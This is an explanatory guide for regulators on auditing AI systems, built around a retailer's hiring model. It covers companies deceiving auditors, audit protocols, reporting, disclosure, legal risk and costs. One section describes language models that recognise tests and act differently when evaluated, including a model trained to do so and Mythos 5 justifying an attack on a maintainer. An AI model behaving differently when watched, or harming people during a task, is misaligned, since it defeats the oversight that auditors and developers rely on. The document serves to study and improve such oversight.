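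A company can also mislead auditors without changing any answers. In *Antagonistic audits of AIs*, Erwan Le Merrer of the French research institute Inria describes a company that must supply a sample of its decisions and picks one that looks fair. An efficient algorithm can pick a sample that is indistinguishable from an honest one.

A company can also give false explanations of its system's decisions. Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compare such a company to a nightclub bouncer, who can turn someone away for a discriminatory reason and blame their shoes. The software can likewise produce a model that doesn't discriminate but gives the same decision, and then explain that model instead of the one in use.

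### Why yes/no answers and public data don't reveal it

An auditor who suspects a company of giving false answers can check whether the answers are plausible, for example by comparing them with a dataset that records which applicants were suitable. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that this check fails if the company knows the auditor's test of plausibility. Some set of answers must be both fair and plausible, because otherwise the auditor could have called the company unfair without asking it anything. A company that knows the tests for fairness and plausibility can send those answers.

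In the retailer's case, false answers can look more accurate than the true ones. According to the later assessment of who was suitable, the model made 290 mistakes on the 1,400 applicants, or 20.7%. These included rejecting 40 suitable people in group B. If the assessment is public, the retailer can choose its 30 false passes from those 40 people, which lowers its measured error rate to 18.6%.

If the assessment is private, the retailer has to pick thirty of group B's rejected applicants at random. Most would be unsuitable, and the error rate would rise to about 22.3%. The auditor would notice only if they knew quite precisely how many mistakes an unmanipulated model makes.

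Seeing scores would help auditors, because they could spot an applicant who passed with a lower score than someone the model rejected. With only yes/no answers, the detector in Goyal and colleagues' simulation did no better than guessing.

### Private data

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested how much private labelled data helps. They trained models to predict employment from Minnesota census records and to recognise features such as smiles in celebrity photographs. They adapted four fairness techniques to manipulate the models' answers. The manipulations could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which was the entire gap in almost all cases.

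Next, they gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled records. The auditor accused the company of cheating if its answers contained more errors than the best model the researchers could train. For recognising smiles, the gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor got more records. For the other tasks, including predicting employment, a company could still hide some of the gap however many records the auditor had.

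The two tasks differ because people mostly agree on what a smile is, so good models make few mistakes and false answers are easy to spot. Deciding who would be a good shop assistant is much more like the employment task, so private data alone probably wouldn't be enough to catch the retailer.

The method also assumes that the auditor's labels are right and that the company can't learn them. It can't work if the labels show no gap between groups, because in that case changing the answers to look fair doesn't make them look less plausible.

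### Queries that look like ordinary use

A company can't alter its answers to auditors if it can't tell who the auditors are. In a 2022 description of Inria's Regalia project, Rottembourg wrote that an audit's queries must be representative and hard for the platform to identify as fictitious. For the retailer, this means the team should send applications through the normal online form, at ordinary times and from different addresses, rather than 300 in one afternoon. The retailer should still delete them before its next retraining, but the team can wait until the test is over to identify them.

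Meta's advert library shows what can happen when a company knows what a regulator looks at. The library lets anyone search the adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and Japanese regulators used it to look for scams. According to a Reuters investigation of internal documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam adverts, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. The aim, according to the documents, was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later added the tactic to a global playbook.

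Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about those adverts, but once Meta had cleaned up the searches that regulators were likely to run, the results no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere on its platforms. A regulator should vary its searches and keep some unpredictable.

### A second source of answers

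Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and others have also proposed comparing answers from at least two sources. The method assumes the company can't falsify all of them consistently. For the retailer, the obvious second source is what happened to real applicants.

If the retailer changed 30 answers, the auditors would see 120 passes in group B, 30 of them false. They could pick ten of the 120 at random and check the recruiters' records or ask the applicants what happened. This would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one person whom the model had rejected. If the retailer had changed only six answers, they would need to check about 37 of the 96 passes for the same chance. Checking the group that benefits from any cheating is much more efficient than checking all the applicants.

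A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because the retailer may have updated its model in between, and a CV's rank also depends on the other CVs in its batch. The team should therefore compare exact scores from the same version.

Godinot and colleagues would make altered answers easier to catch by hiding which ones the auditor will use. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of test cases.
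2. The company runs its model on the whole list and commits to the answers, using a cryptographic code that would expose later changes.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random sample. A technique called private information retrieval lets the company's computer return an answer without revealing which one the auditor requested.

The sample includes some "canaries", cases where the auditor already knows the true answer from another source. The company can then no longer alter only the sampled answers and has to spread any changes over the whole list.

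The researchers calculated how this would affect a company that wanted to hide half of its gap if the list were twice as long as the sample. For race in a dataset of US defendants, the company would have to change 156 answers instead of 39. The auditor's chance of catching the company would rise from 68% to 90% with 50 canaries, and from 20% to 37% with ten. But for language groups in a dataset of social media posts, even 50 canaries would catch only 2.8% of cheats, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary audit, because the gap was tiny and one group was small.

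Hiding the sample roughly doubled the auditor's chances in most of these calculations. In an ordinary audit, the company can remove exactly half its gap, but when it doesn't know the sample, it has to remove the whole gap to be reasonably safe. The number of canaries made a bigger difference, so a regulator with little time should use it to collect true answers. The protocol can't stop a company from treating everybody on the list better than its real users.

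### Restricting the type of model

A company could answer an auditor's questions honestly and then replace the model after the audit. One proposed safeguard requires the company to declare its type of model before the audit. Any replacement must then be of the same type and give the same answers to those questions.

This can work well for a simple model. If the retailer used a scorecard that added points for five qualifications, a few hundred answers would rule out most other scorecards. But a large neural network can memorise the answers it gave the auditor and treat everybody else differently. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), by Godinot and others, proved that if a model can fit any data, no method of choosing questions beats a random sample.

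In his doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot reports tests of four types of model on three datasets, with an auditor who could query a tenth of the records. Choosing the settings that made a model hardest to audit usually reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Decision trees lost the most accuracy. A company therefore loses little accuracy by using a model that is hard to audit, and it may have chosen that model for good reasons.

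A regulator should still ask what type of model the system uses, because the type indicates how long a clean test result is likely to remain valid. For a large language model, a clean result is weak evidence about any later version.

### Detecting a later replacement

A fingerprint is a set of queries and answers that identifies a model. The auditor records it during the audit, repeats the queries later and checks whether the answers have changed. Godinot compared published methods with a simple baseline that uses inputs the original model gets wrong, since models tend to make different mistakes. At a false alarm rate of 5%, most published methods did no better than the baseline, so a university team can start with the simple method. Many fingerprints, though, are designed to recognise a stolen model even after a thief has modified it, whereas an auditor wants to detect modifications.

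The retailer could also recognise fingerprint queries it has seen before and return the old answers. The team can avoid this by using the working copy of version 4.2 that the regulator ordered the retailer to keep. The team runs 200 new CVs through the copy in the secure room, then submits them to the live system and compares the scores. If an update changed the scores of 2% of CVs, the team would have about a 98% chance of noticing.

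This assumes the copy was the version in use. The regulator should have somebody take the copy directly from the live server and compute its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The server can then record the hash, the time and the score with every real decision. If the retailer sends the regulator a hash of each day's log, it can't later rewrite the log without detection. The team can rerun a random sample of logged applications through the copy, although this won't reveal decisions the retailer never logged.

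A single test on a date the retailer knew about shows only how the system behaved that day. Repeating the test on unannounced dates gives some evidence of how it behaves at other times.

### Models that notice tests

All these checks compare what a company shows auditors with what it shows everybody else. They don't help much if the company runs the same model for both but the model behaves differently when it is being audited. That is unlikely to matter for software that only scores CVs, but it is a serious problem for AI agents and chatbots.

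*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them questions to find out whether they could tell the two apart. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did better than that developer's older ones. The benchmark does not measure how often models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested, or how often they act on it.

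Some models mention that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Even 80% could understate how often the model recognises a test, since it may not always mention it. Monitoring the model in use may not solve the problem. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

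It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on their answers. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema notes that Anthropic's review linked test awareness to a concrete choice by its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

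A model might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 did when it justified attacking a software project's maintainer.

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent test runs without doing anything harmful. As with the 300 failed attacks, the upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour is about 1%. But if in 80% of the runs the agent mentioned that it might be in a test, only 60 runs remain where it didn't, and the upper bound from those is about 5%. The 1% figure still holds if suspicion doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but the team needs evidence for that.

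An auditor can get some evidence of how a model behaves outside tests by replaying tasks from real use, or by rewriting the test until models find it hard to recognise, which Li and colleagues' software can measure. With white-box access, the auditor can also try to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with users. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. If the evidence is that weak, declining is better than reporting a clean result with a footnote.

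### Warning signs

Each of these can have an innocent explanation, but a team that sees one should check a second source before it reports a clean result:

- The company insists on seeing the test cases in advance, or allows queries only through a special account.
- The gap shrinks soon after the regulator announces the audit, or the ratio lands just above the legal threshold.
- Applicants pass with lower scores than others whom the model rejected.
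- Real applicants remember a different outcome from the one in the audit data.
- The same CV gets a different score on another day, with no recorded change of version.
- Logs have gaps, or the hash of the live model doesn't match that of the copy.
- Audit queries take noticeably longer to answer than ordinary ones.
- A language model often mentions that it may be in a test, or behaves much better in invented scenarios than in replays of real tasks.

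## Writing the report and getting it acted on

The team that tested the retailer's hiring model knows what it did. The regulator's lawyers, the retailer's experts and perhaps a judge have only the written report. The regulator should send it back if any of these items is missing:

| What the team should state | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Question | Did version 4.2 put women who applied online for shop-floor jobs in the top group at 0.8 times the men's rate or more? |
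| Version and dates | Version 4.2, copied from the live server on 2 November 2026; applications from 1 May to 31 October |
| Access granted and refused | All applications, scores, ranks and interview decisions; the retailer refused a request for the weights |
| Method | A comparison of selection rates, with a threshold the team had fixed before it saw any data |
| Results with uncertainty | The number of applicants in each group, both rates, the ratio and its confidence interval |
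| What the team did not test | Warehouse jobs, ethnicity, disability, and what recruiters did with the ranking |
| Conflicts of interest | The regulator chose and paid the team; a seller of hiring software funds one of the laboratory's doctoral students |
| Records | The code, and the date, input and answer of every query; the regulator stores anything with personal data |
| Expiry | The findings lapse when the retailer retrains the model |

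Evaluators often leave out half of this list. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) drew up a similar template from 25 earlier papers and used it to score 20 reports, published between 2023 and 2025, on advanced AI models. Eighteen of the 20 discussed the limits of the testing. Only seven gave details of the evaluators' resources, such as their access to the model, computing power or time. Three covered how people were selected, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those three mostly described the people hired to provide a human comparison. None set out when its findings would expire.

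Most of the 20 reports came from developers. Seven came from outside bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, and these did worse than the developers' reports at disclosing how the evaluators were chosen and paid. All seven scored zero on this point. The scale only runs from zero to two, and the scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. Still, a regulator shouldn't assume that an experienced evaluator will volunteer this information.

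Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only eight called for details about the integrity of the process, and only two for details of access and resources. The regulator can't rely on existing rules to require these details, so it should put the whole list into the terms of reference.

In interviews, ten experts warned that policymakers have little time and often read these reports only at a high level. The team should put the question, the answer and the most important limit on the first page, because many readers will stop there.

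Someone else must be able to repeat the work from the records, so a colleague who took no part in the audit should rerun the analysis from the stored files before the team delivers the report. This catches simple mistakes that can change a result. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

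### Wording the conclusion

The conclusion should answer the question in the terms of reference and go no further. The regulator decides whether the retailer broke the law, so the team should avoid "unlawful" and "compliant". It should also avoid "fair", "safe" and "passed", because the retailer will quote those words without the limits. If the team finds a flaw, it can write:

> Among online applicants for shop-floor jobs from 1 May to 31 October 2026, version 4.2 put 350 of 5,000 women (7%) and 500 of 5,000 men (10%) in the top 10% of their batch. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.614 to 0.798), below the agreed threshold of 0.8. The team did not establish the cause.

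Anyone can recalculate the ratio from these counts. The upper limit is given to three decimal places because rounding it to 0.80 would make it appear to reach the threshold.

A privacy test that finds nothing needs its limits in the same sentence as its result:

> Four membership inference attacks showed no clear difference between 1,000 applications in the training data and 1,000 that the retailer had set aside. The best attack flagged 12 of the training applications and 10 of the others. The attacks used the model's exact scores but not its weights, and stronger attacks might show a difference.

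The retailer would no doubt prefer "no personal data leaked", but the team doesn't know that.

Sometimes the data can't support an answer either way:

> The team cannot say whether version 4.2 disadvantages group B. The retailer supplied records for only 140 applicants, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 23 percentage points against group B to 8 points in its favour.

A team that writes this should add how many records would settle the question. If the real gap is about 7.5 points, records for roughly 540 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The team should also explain why it had so few records. If the retailer withheld the rest, the regulator can use its powers to get them.

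A confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. In November 2026 METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before late 2025. According to the consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that reflected only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The retailer's auditors could similarly report how the ratio changes when they count each person once or leave out applicants who withdrew.

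An auditor may also have to judge a report that the company wrote about itself. METR's review of Anthropic's February report is a good model. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. A regulator needs to know both whether the company's conclusion is right and whether its evidence is adequate, because a company that reaches the right conclusion on poor evidence may get the next one wrong.

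### When a test counts as evidence

A scientifically sound test can still fail as evidence in court. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) explains the problem using French civil procedure, which distinguishes admissibility, whether the judge will consider the evidence at all, from evidential value, how much weight the judge gives it.

Admissibility depends largely on how the auditor got the evidence. In 2022, French civil courts generally rejected evidence obtained illegally or unfairly, unless the judge found the breach both necessary and proportionate. In December 2023 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, relaxed the rule. A civil judge may now admit unfairly obtained evidence if a party can't prove its case without it and the intrusion on the other side's rights is strictly proportionate. An auditor who could have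 used a less intrusive method still risks having the evidence excluded. A regulator with a legal power to inspect the system avoids most of these problems, which is a strong reason to run the test under that power.

For evidential value, Le Merrer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of audit and name them after police work:

- A "Bobby" audit checks a precise rule, as a constable checks for badly parked cars. If a flight-booking site claims to sort flights by price, one dearer flight listed above a cheaper one is enough to disprove the claim. A court official can repeat the search by hand, so the result should carry as much weight as if a person had found it.
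- A "Sherlock" audit investigates how a system behaves more generally. The auditor typically sends many queries, trains an imitation of the system on the answers and studies the imitation. The company can always reply that the imitation is wrong.

A Bobby audit is simpler than a Sherlock audit but can carry more legal risk. A Bobby audit of hiring software, for example, may need real CVs, and a judge could refuse to consider the results if the auditor had no right to use the CVs. A Sherlock audit can use invented data, but when Le Merrer and colleagues were writing, no French court had decided how much weight such an audit deserves. They thought it could become anything from strong proof to background evidence.

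Suppose the team can't inspect the retailer's model, so it trains an imitation and finds that the imitation ranks applicants lower for career breaks. The team should then test the real model with pairs of invented CVs that are identical except for a career break, and show the judge those results rather than the imitation's.

Even if the measurement is perfect, the other side can argue that the claim the auditor tested doesn't accurately reflect the law. The report should therefore record why the regulator's lawyers approved that claim.

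### A full version and a public one

The regulator should receive the full report. The public has an interest in the findings too, but the report may contain personal data, trade secrets or the exact phrase that causes the model to fail, so the usual solution is to publish a version without them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are a useful example because METR had important information that the public did not.

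Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked in October only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low, as Anthropic claimed. But examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of that version would have trusted the monitoring too much without being able to tell.

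Another section of the same report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version described the effect as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

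The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out the important part, the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When a result is this close to a threshold, the public version should give the estimate and its range.

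METR's own assessment of the speed-up, published the same day, by contrast gave readers the conclusion without most of the evidence, because Anthropic had redacted it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew what kinds of evidence were missing. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

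Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It defends this arrangement on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In September, before Anthropic published this defence, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control are still unsettled, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. An accountant can certify a company's books in one paragraph because other accountants agree on how to check them. Auditors of advanced AI have no such agreement yet, so a bare assurance from them is worth much less.

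Cotra's argument is stronger for new kinds of risk than for the retailer, whose selection rates anyone can understand from a short table. In both cases, a regulator can improve on what METR had to accept. The regulator, not the company, should decide on each cut. The public version should mark where each cut falls, give the reason for it and the date it ends, and show whether any conclusion depends on what was cut. Someone who has read both versions should confirm that the public one wouldn't lead a sensible reader to a different conclusion.

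### Flaw reports

As soon as the team confirms a flaw, it sends a structured notice, called a flaw report, to the people who can fix the flaw or act on it. If the flaw is, for example, that adding a certain phrase to a weak CV moves it into the top group, one page is enough. The report gives the model's version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, how often those steps worked, who could be harmed, and any sign that applicants already use the phrase.

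*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI lags far behind software security in handling reports of flaws. Software companies have long had a place to send security bugs, but someone who finds that a chatbot gives worse advice to women may have nowhere obvious to report it. The paper calls for a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports on a broad range of flaws and offer researchers a safe harbour, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected.

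Once the regulator and the system's owner have the report, the owner needs a deadline for fixing the problems. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and seven days if attackers are already exploiting it. Some AI researchers follow the same practice. The team that made ChatGPT output training data by asking it to repeat a word reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

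The same deadline doesn't suit every flaw. Keeping a security flaw secret protects people, because publishing the phrase would teach more applicants to use it. But secrecy doesn't help women whom the model ranks too low, and some of them miss out on interviews each week that the problem stays secret. Once the team has confirmed a discriminatory gap, the regulator should consider ordering the retailer to stop using the ranking immediately, even if a proper repair needs months of retraining.

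One flaw can also affect many companies. Suppose the retailer bought its model from a supplier that has 11 other customers, and the phrase also works on a rival supplier's model. If the team tells only the retailer, everyone else stays exposed. If it tells 13 companies, one of them will probably leak. A reasonable order is:

1. Tell the two suppliers first, since only they can repair the models.
2. Tell the retailers on the same day that a flaw exists and that recruiters should read top-ranked CVs with extra care, without revealing the phrase.
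3. Set one publication date for everybody, because a supplier that announces its repair early gives the flaw away to attackers of the other.
4. Publish the type of flaw and which versions are safe. The exact phrase can wait until most customers have updated.

The university team shouldn't have to manage this disclosure, because it may not have permission to test the rival's model and may not know who the customers are. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated this kind of disclosure for software for decades, and Longpre and colleagues want a comparable center for AI. Without one, the regulator has to pass the reports on, including to regulators in other countries where the suppliers do business.

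### Incident reports that developers owe the authorities

Flaw reports come from outside the company, but some developers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents themselves. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, they have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report.

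California's definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover a biased hiring model, and a leak of 200,000 job applications would fall under data protection law instead.

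Auditors will see little of these reports because California exempts them from its public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so an auditor may not be able to tell which developer had the incident. The state can share the reports with other state agencies and the federal government, so a regulator may be able to get them when an academic can't. A regulator that commissions an audit of an advanced model should ask for any incident reports before testing starts, and the terms of reference should state whether the audit team may read them. If the regulator has the power, it can also order the developer to hand over its own copies.

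California's office must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a university team that discovers one can report it directly rather than rely on the developer to do so.

### What happens after the report

Academic audits have often produced only a published paper. Birhane and colleagues, whose review covers 2018 to 2022, found that academics rarely demanded a specific change when they reported their findings. Among audits of particular products, models or algorithms, some form of the word "bias" appeared in 32.5% of the abstracts and "accountability" in 14%. The most visible changes tended to come after researchers publicly named the company and journalists, activists or regulators then took up the case. Effects can take years to appear and are hard to trace, so the review may have missed some.

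Gender Shades, the audit of software that classifies gender from photographs, is the best-known success. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. The second test gave decent evidence, which the first alone could not, that naming the companies caused the improvement. It isn't proof, because the researchers didn't choose at random which companies to name, and the named ones knew what kind of test to expect.

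The non-profit law firm Foxglove instead built legal challenges around people whom algorithms had harmed. Birhane and colleagues credit its work with helping to reverse the UK's use of an algorithm to grade A-level exams and to halt another that sorted visa applications. Foxglove had clients and a specific demand. Most academics have neither, but a regulator can make the demand itself.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and respond to any recommendations. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must include recommendations and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt an implementation report, in which it sets out what it will do or justifies not following a recommendation. It must publish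 the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public versions, but must give the authorities the complete text and its reasons for each removal.

The third yearly round of audits was due in late November 2026 for the first platforms the Commission designated. If an auditor gave a negative opinion on the same duty in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the platform's promised measures evidently didn't work, and the Commission has a good place to begin an investigation. A run of positive opinions is harder to interpret, because each platform chooses and pays its own auditor.

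The regulator could impose the same routine on the retailer. The retailer would have a month to accept each recommendation with a completion date or refuse it with reasons, and the regulator would publish the reply next to the audit. Before the first report comes out, the regulator should also book the university team for a second test. If the retailer replaces version 4.2 in March, the team can run the stored code on the new version's first few thousand applicants and check whether the ratio has moved from 0.70.

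## Protecting, paying and staffing academic auditors

The researcher who wrote the code may have left for an AI company, and the university's funding may have run out, by the time the retailer's new model is ready for its second test. Researchers who work without a regulator's backing may also face legal threats from the company they audit.

### Legal risks of testing without permission

In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and it also lets companies sue. In 2016 Christian Sandvig and three other academics challenged the law in court because they wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination with invented job seekers, which the sites' terms of service forbade. In 2020 a federal court ruled that breaking such terms isn't in itself a crime under the Act. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge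 good-faith security research. The policy defines this as research into security flaws, so it may not cover tests for bias, and it doesn't stop companies from suing. The UK passed its Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a defence for research.

Breaking terms of service can still be a breach of contract. Red-teaming consists largely of automated queries and attempts to get around safeguards, which AI companies' terms often ban. A company rarely needs to sue, because it can close the researcher's account.

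US copyright law forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, including software. It has an exemption for good-faith security research, and researchers asked for another to cover tests of AI systems for bias and similar faults. The US Copyright Office advised against the new exemption in October 2024, mainly because the researchers' problems came from account bans and terms of service rather than from the copyright law.

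Data protection law applies to researchers as well as companies. A team in the EU that collects real CVs needs a legal basis, has to keep the data secure and may have to tell the applicants.

A regulator's mandate reduces all four risks but doesn't remove them:

| Risk | What the mandate changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse | An order under the regulator's powers can authorise access to the retailer's system | Systems that belong to others, such as the retailer's cloud provider, and any test outside the agreed scope |
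| Terms of service | The retailer can't use its terms to block a test that it is legally obliged to allow | The terms of any commercial AI model the team uses as a tool |
| Bypassing protections | US law exempts authorised investigations by government, including by people under contract to it | Other countries' rules, which the regulator's lawyers should check |
| Data protection | The regulator can provide the legal basis and written instructions | Duties to secure the data, limit its use, delete it and report leaks |

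The US computer-misuse law exempts investigations by law enforcement agencies but does not mention their contractors. A university team should therefore ask for written authorisation that names its members, the systems and the dates. If the team plans to use an AI model to carry out attacks, it should also warn the model's supplier, because an automatic filter could close the team's account during the audit.

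### Researchers whom companies cut off or sued

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts they saw and sent them to the researchers. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its advert library. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the Commission replied publicly that the order didn't bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

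In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had broken the platform's terms by collecting posts automatically, and that the reports had cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed.

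Neither the researchers nor the non-profit was working for a regulator. A regulator could have ordered Facebook to preserve the researchers' access, but Edelson and McCoy had only a supportive letter, which arrived after Facebook had disabled their accounts. The non-profit won in the lower court after eight months of litigation, which a small laboratory might not be able to afford.

### The safe-harbour proposal

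Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI developers to make two promises:

- A legal safe harbour: the company won't sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws.
- A technical safe harbour: the company won't suspend their accounts for such tests. Because a company can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who sends the same prompts, universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance. Anyone whose account the company suspends could appeal and get reasons.

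The technical promise not to ban auditors' accounts matters more for everyday work than the legal one, because bans are much more common than lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that some already protected security research, but often not other kinds of safety testing. Companies' own access programmes didn't fill the gap, because the companies chose who could take part.

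Experts at a joint Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop also called for legal protection, according to Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). Companies and lawmakers have since adopted parts of the idea. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service. The code is voluntary, the promise covers only the most capable models, and Meta refused to sign. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise for AI research that companies can adopt. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in late 2025 to protect people who look for security flaws in good faith and report them promptly.

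Most of this protection still favours security research. A researcher who finds that a hiring model ranks women too low is much less protected than one who finds a way to steal the model, and nobody has asked ordinary retailers to promise anything. A regulator could publish its own short policy saying what testing it regards as good-faith, and that it will tell a court so if a company sues over such testing.

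### What one audit costs

Universities seldom publish the cost of an audit. The budget below is for the retailer's hiring model, with assumed prices at an American university:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher | One month | $18,000 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | Six months | $44,000 |
| Research engineer | Three months | $35,000 |
| Colleague who reruns the analysis | Two weeks | $4,000 |
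| Computing | Laptops and a few hundred hours on rented processors | $2,000 |
| Secure storage and visits to the secure room | | $11,000 |
| Legal and data protection review | 60 hours at $300 | $18,000 |
| Insurance | Cover for claims by the retailer or its applicants | $5,000 |
| University overheads | 50% of the above | $68,500 |
| **Total** | | **$205,500** |

Staff account for almost three-quarters of the cost before overheads. If the regulator refuses to pay overheads, the university would have to find $68,500 for buildings, administrators and the ethics committee, so a head of department might turn down the work. Insurance is the hardest cost to predict. Many universities' insurance policies exclude deliberate attacks on computers, and it may be cheaper for the regulator to cover the team's legal costs itself, provided the team stays within its instructions.

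Computing is cheap here only because the model is small. Stan (2026) also reports, in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, that the Hugging Face investigators had $400,000 of free credits, nearly twice the retailer's whole budget. Few laboratories could afford that, so a regulator that wants a university to do similar work has to buy the credits or order the developer to supply them.

The second test in the spring should cost much less, because the code and the legal documents already exist. But if the postdoctoral researcher's contract ends before then, a replacement may need weeks to understand the code. Paying at the outset for two extra months of the original researcher's time, about $15,000 before overheads, would be a sensible precaution.

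### Confidential work and academic careers

A doctoral student who needs papers to get a job may spend a year auditing the retailer and finish with an excellent report that nobody outside the regulator can read. A professor with a permanent post can go without a publication much more easily than the student who does most of the work.

Regulators can reduce the problem through the terms of reference. The team could publish its code and method, tested on invented data, while the findings stay confidential. Confidentiality could end on a fixed date, before the student needs to apply for jobs. Better still, the regulator could pay for a research engineer or postdoctoral researcher to do the routine analysis, so that no student's thesis depends on it.

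Universities can also change what they reward. The UK's national assessment of research in 2021 accepted confidential reports to outside bodies and based a quarter of the overall score on effects outside academia. An audit that led a regulator to act could count under such rules if the regulator confirmed in writing what the audit achieved, which would take very little effort.

Auditors also report difficulties beyond publishing. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people in the field in 2022 and interviewed ten. Only 1% of survey respondents considered existing regulation sufficient. Participants described barriers including poor access to systems, limited resources, a lack of agreed standards, and companies' freedom to ignore audit results. The respondents included consultants and companies' own staff, so the survey doesn't show how common each barrier is among academics. It also predates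 ChatGPT and most of today's AI laws.

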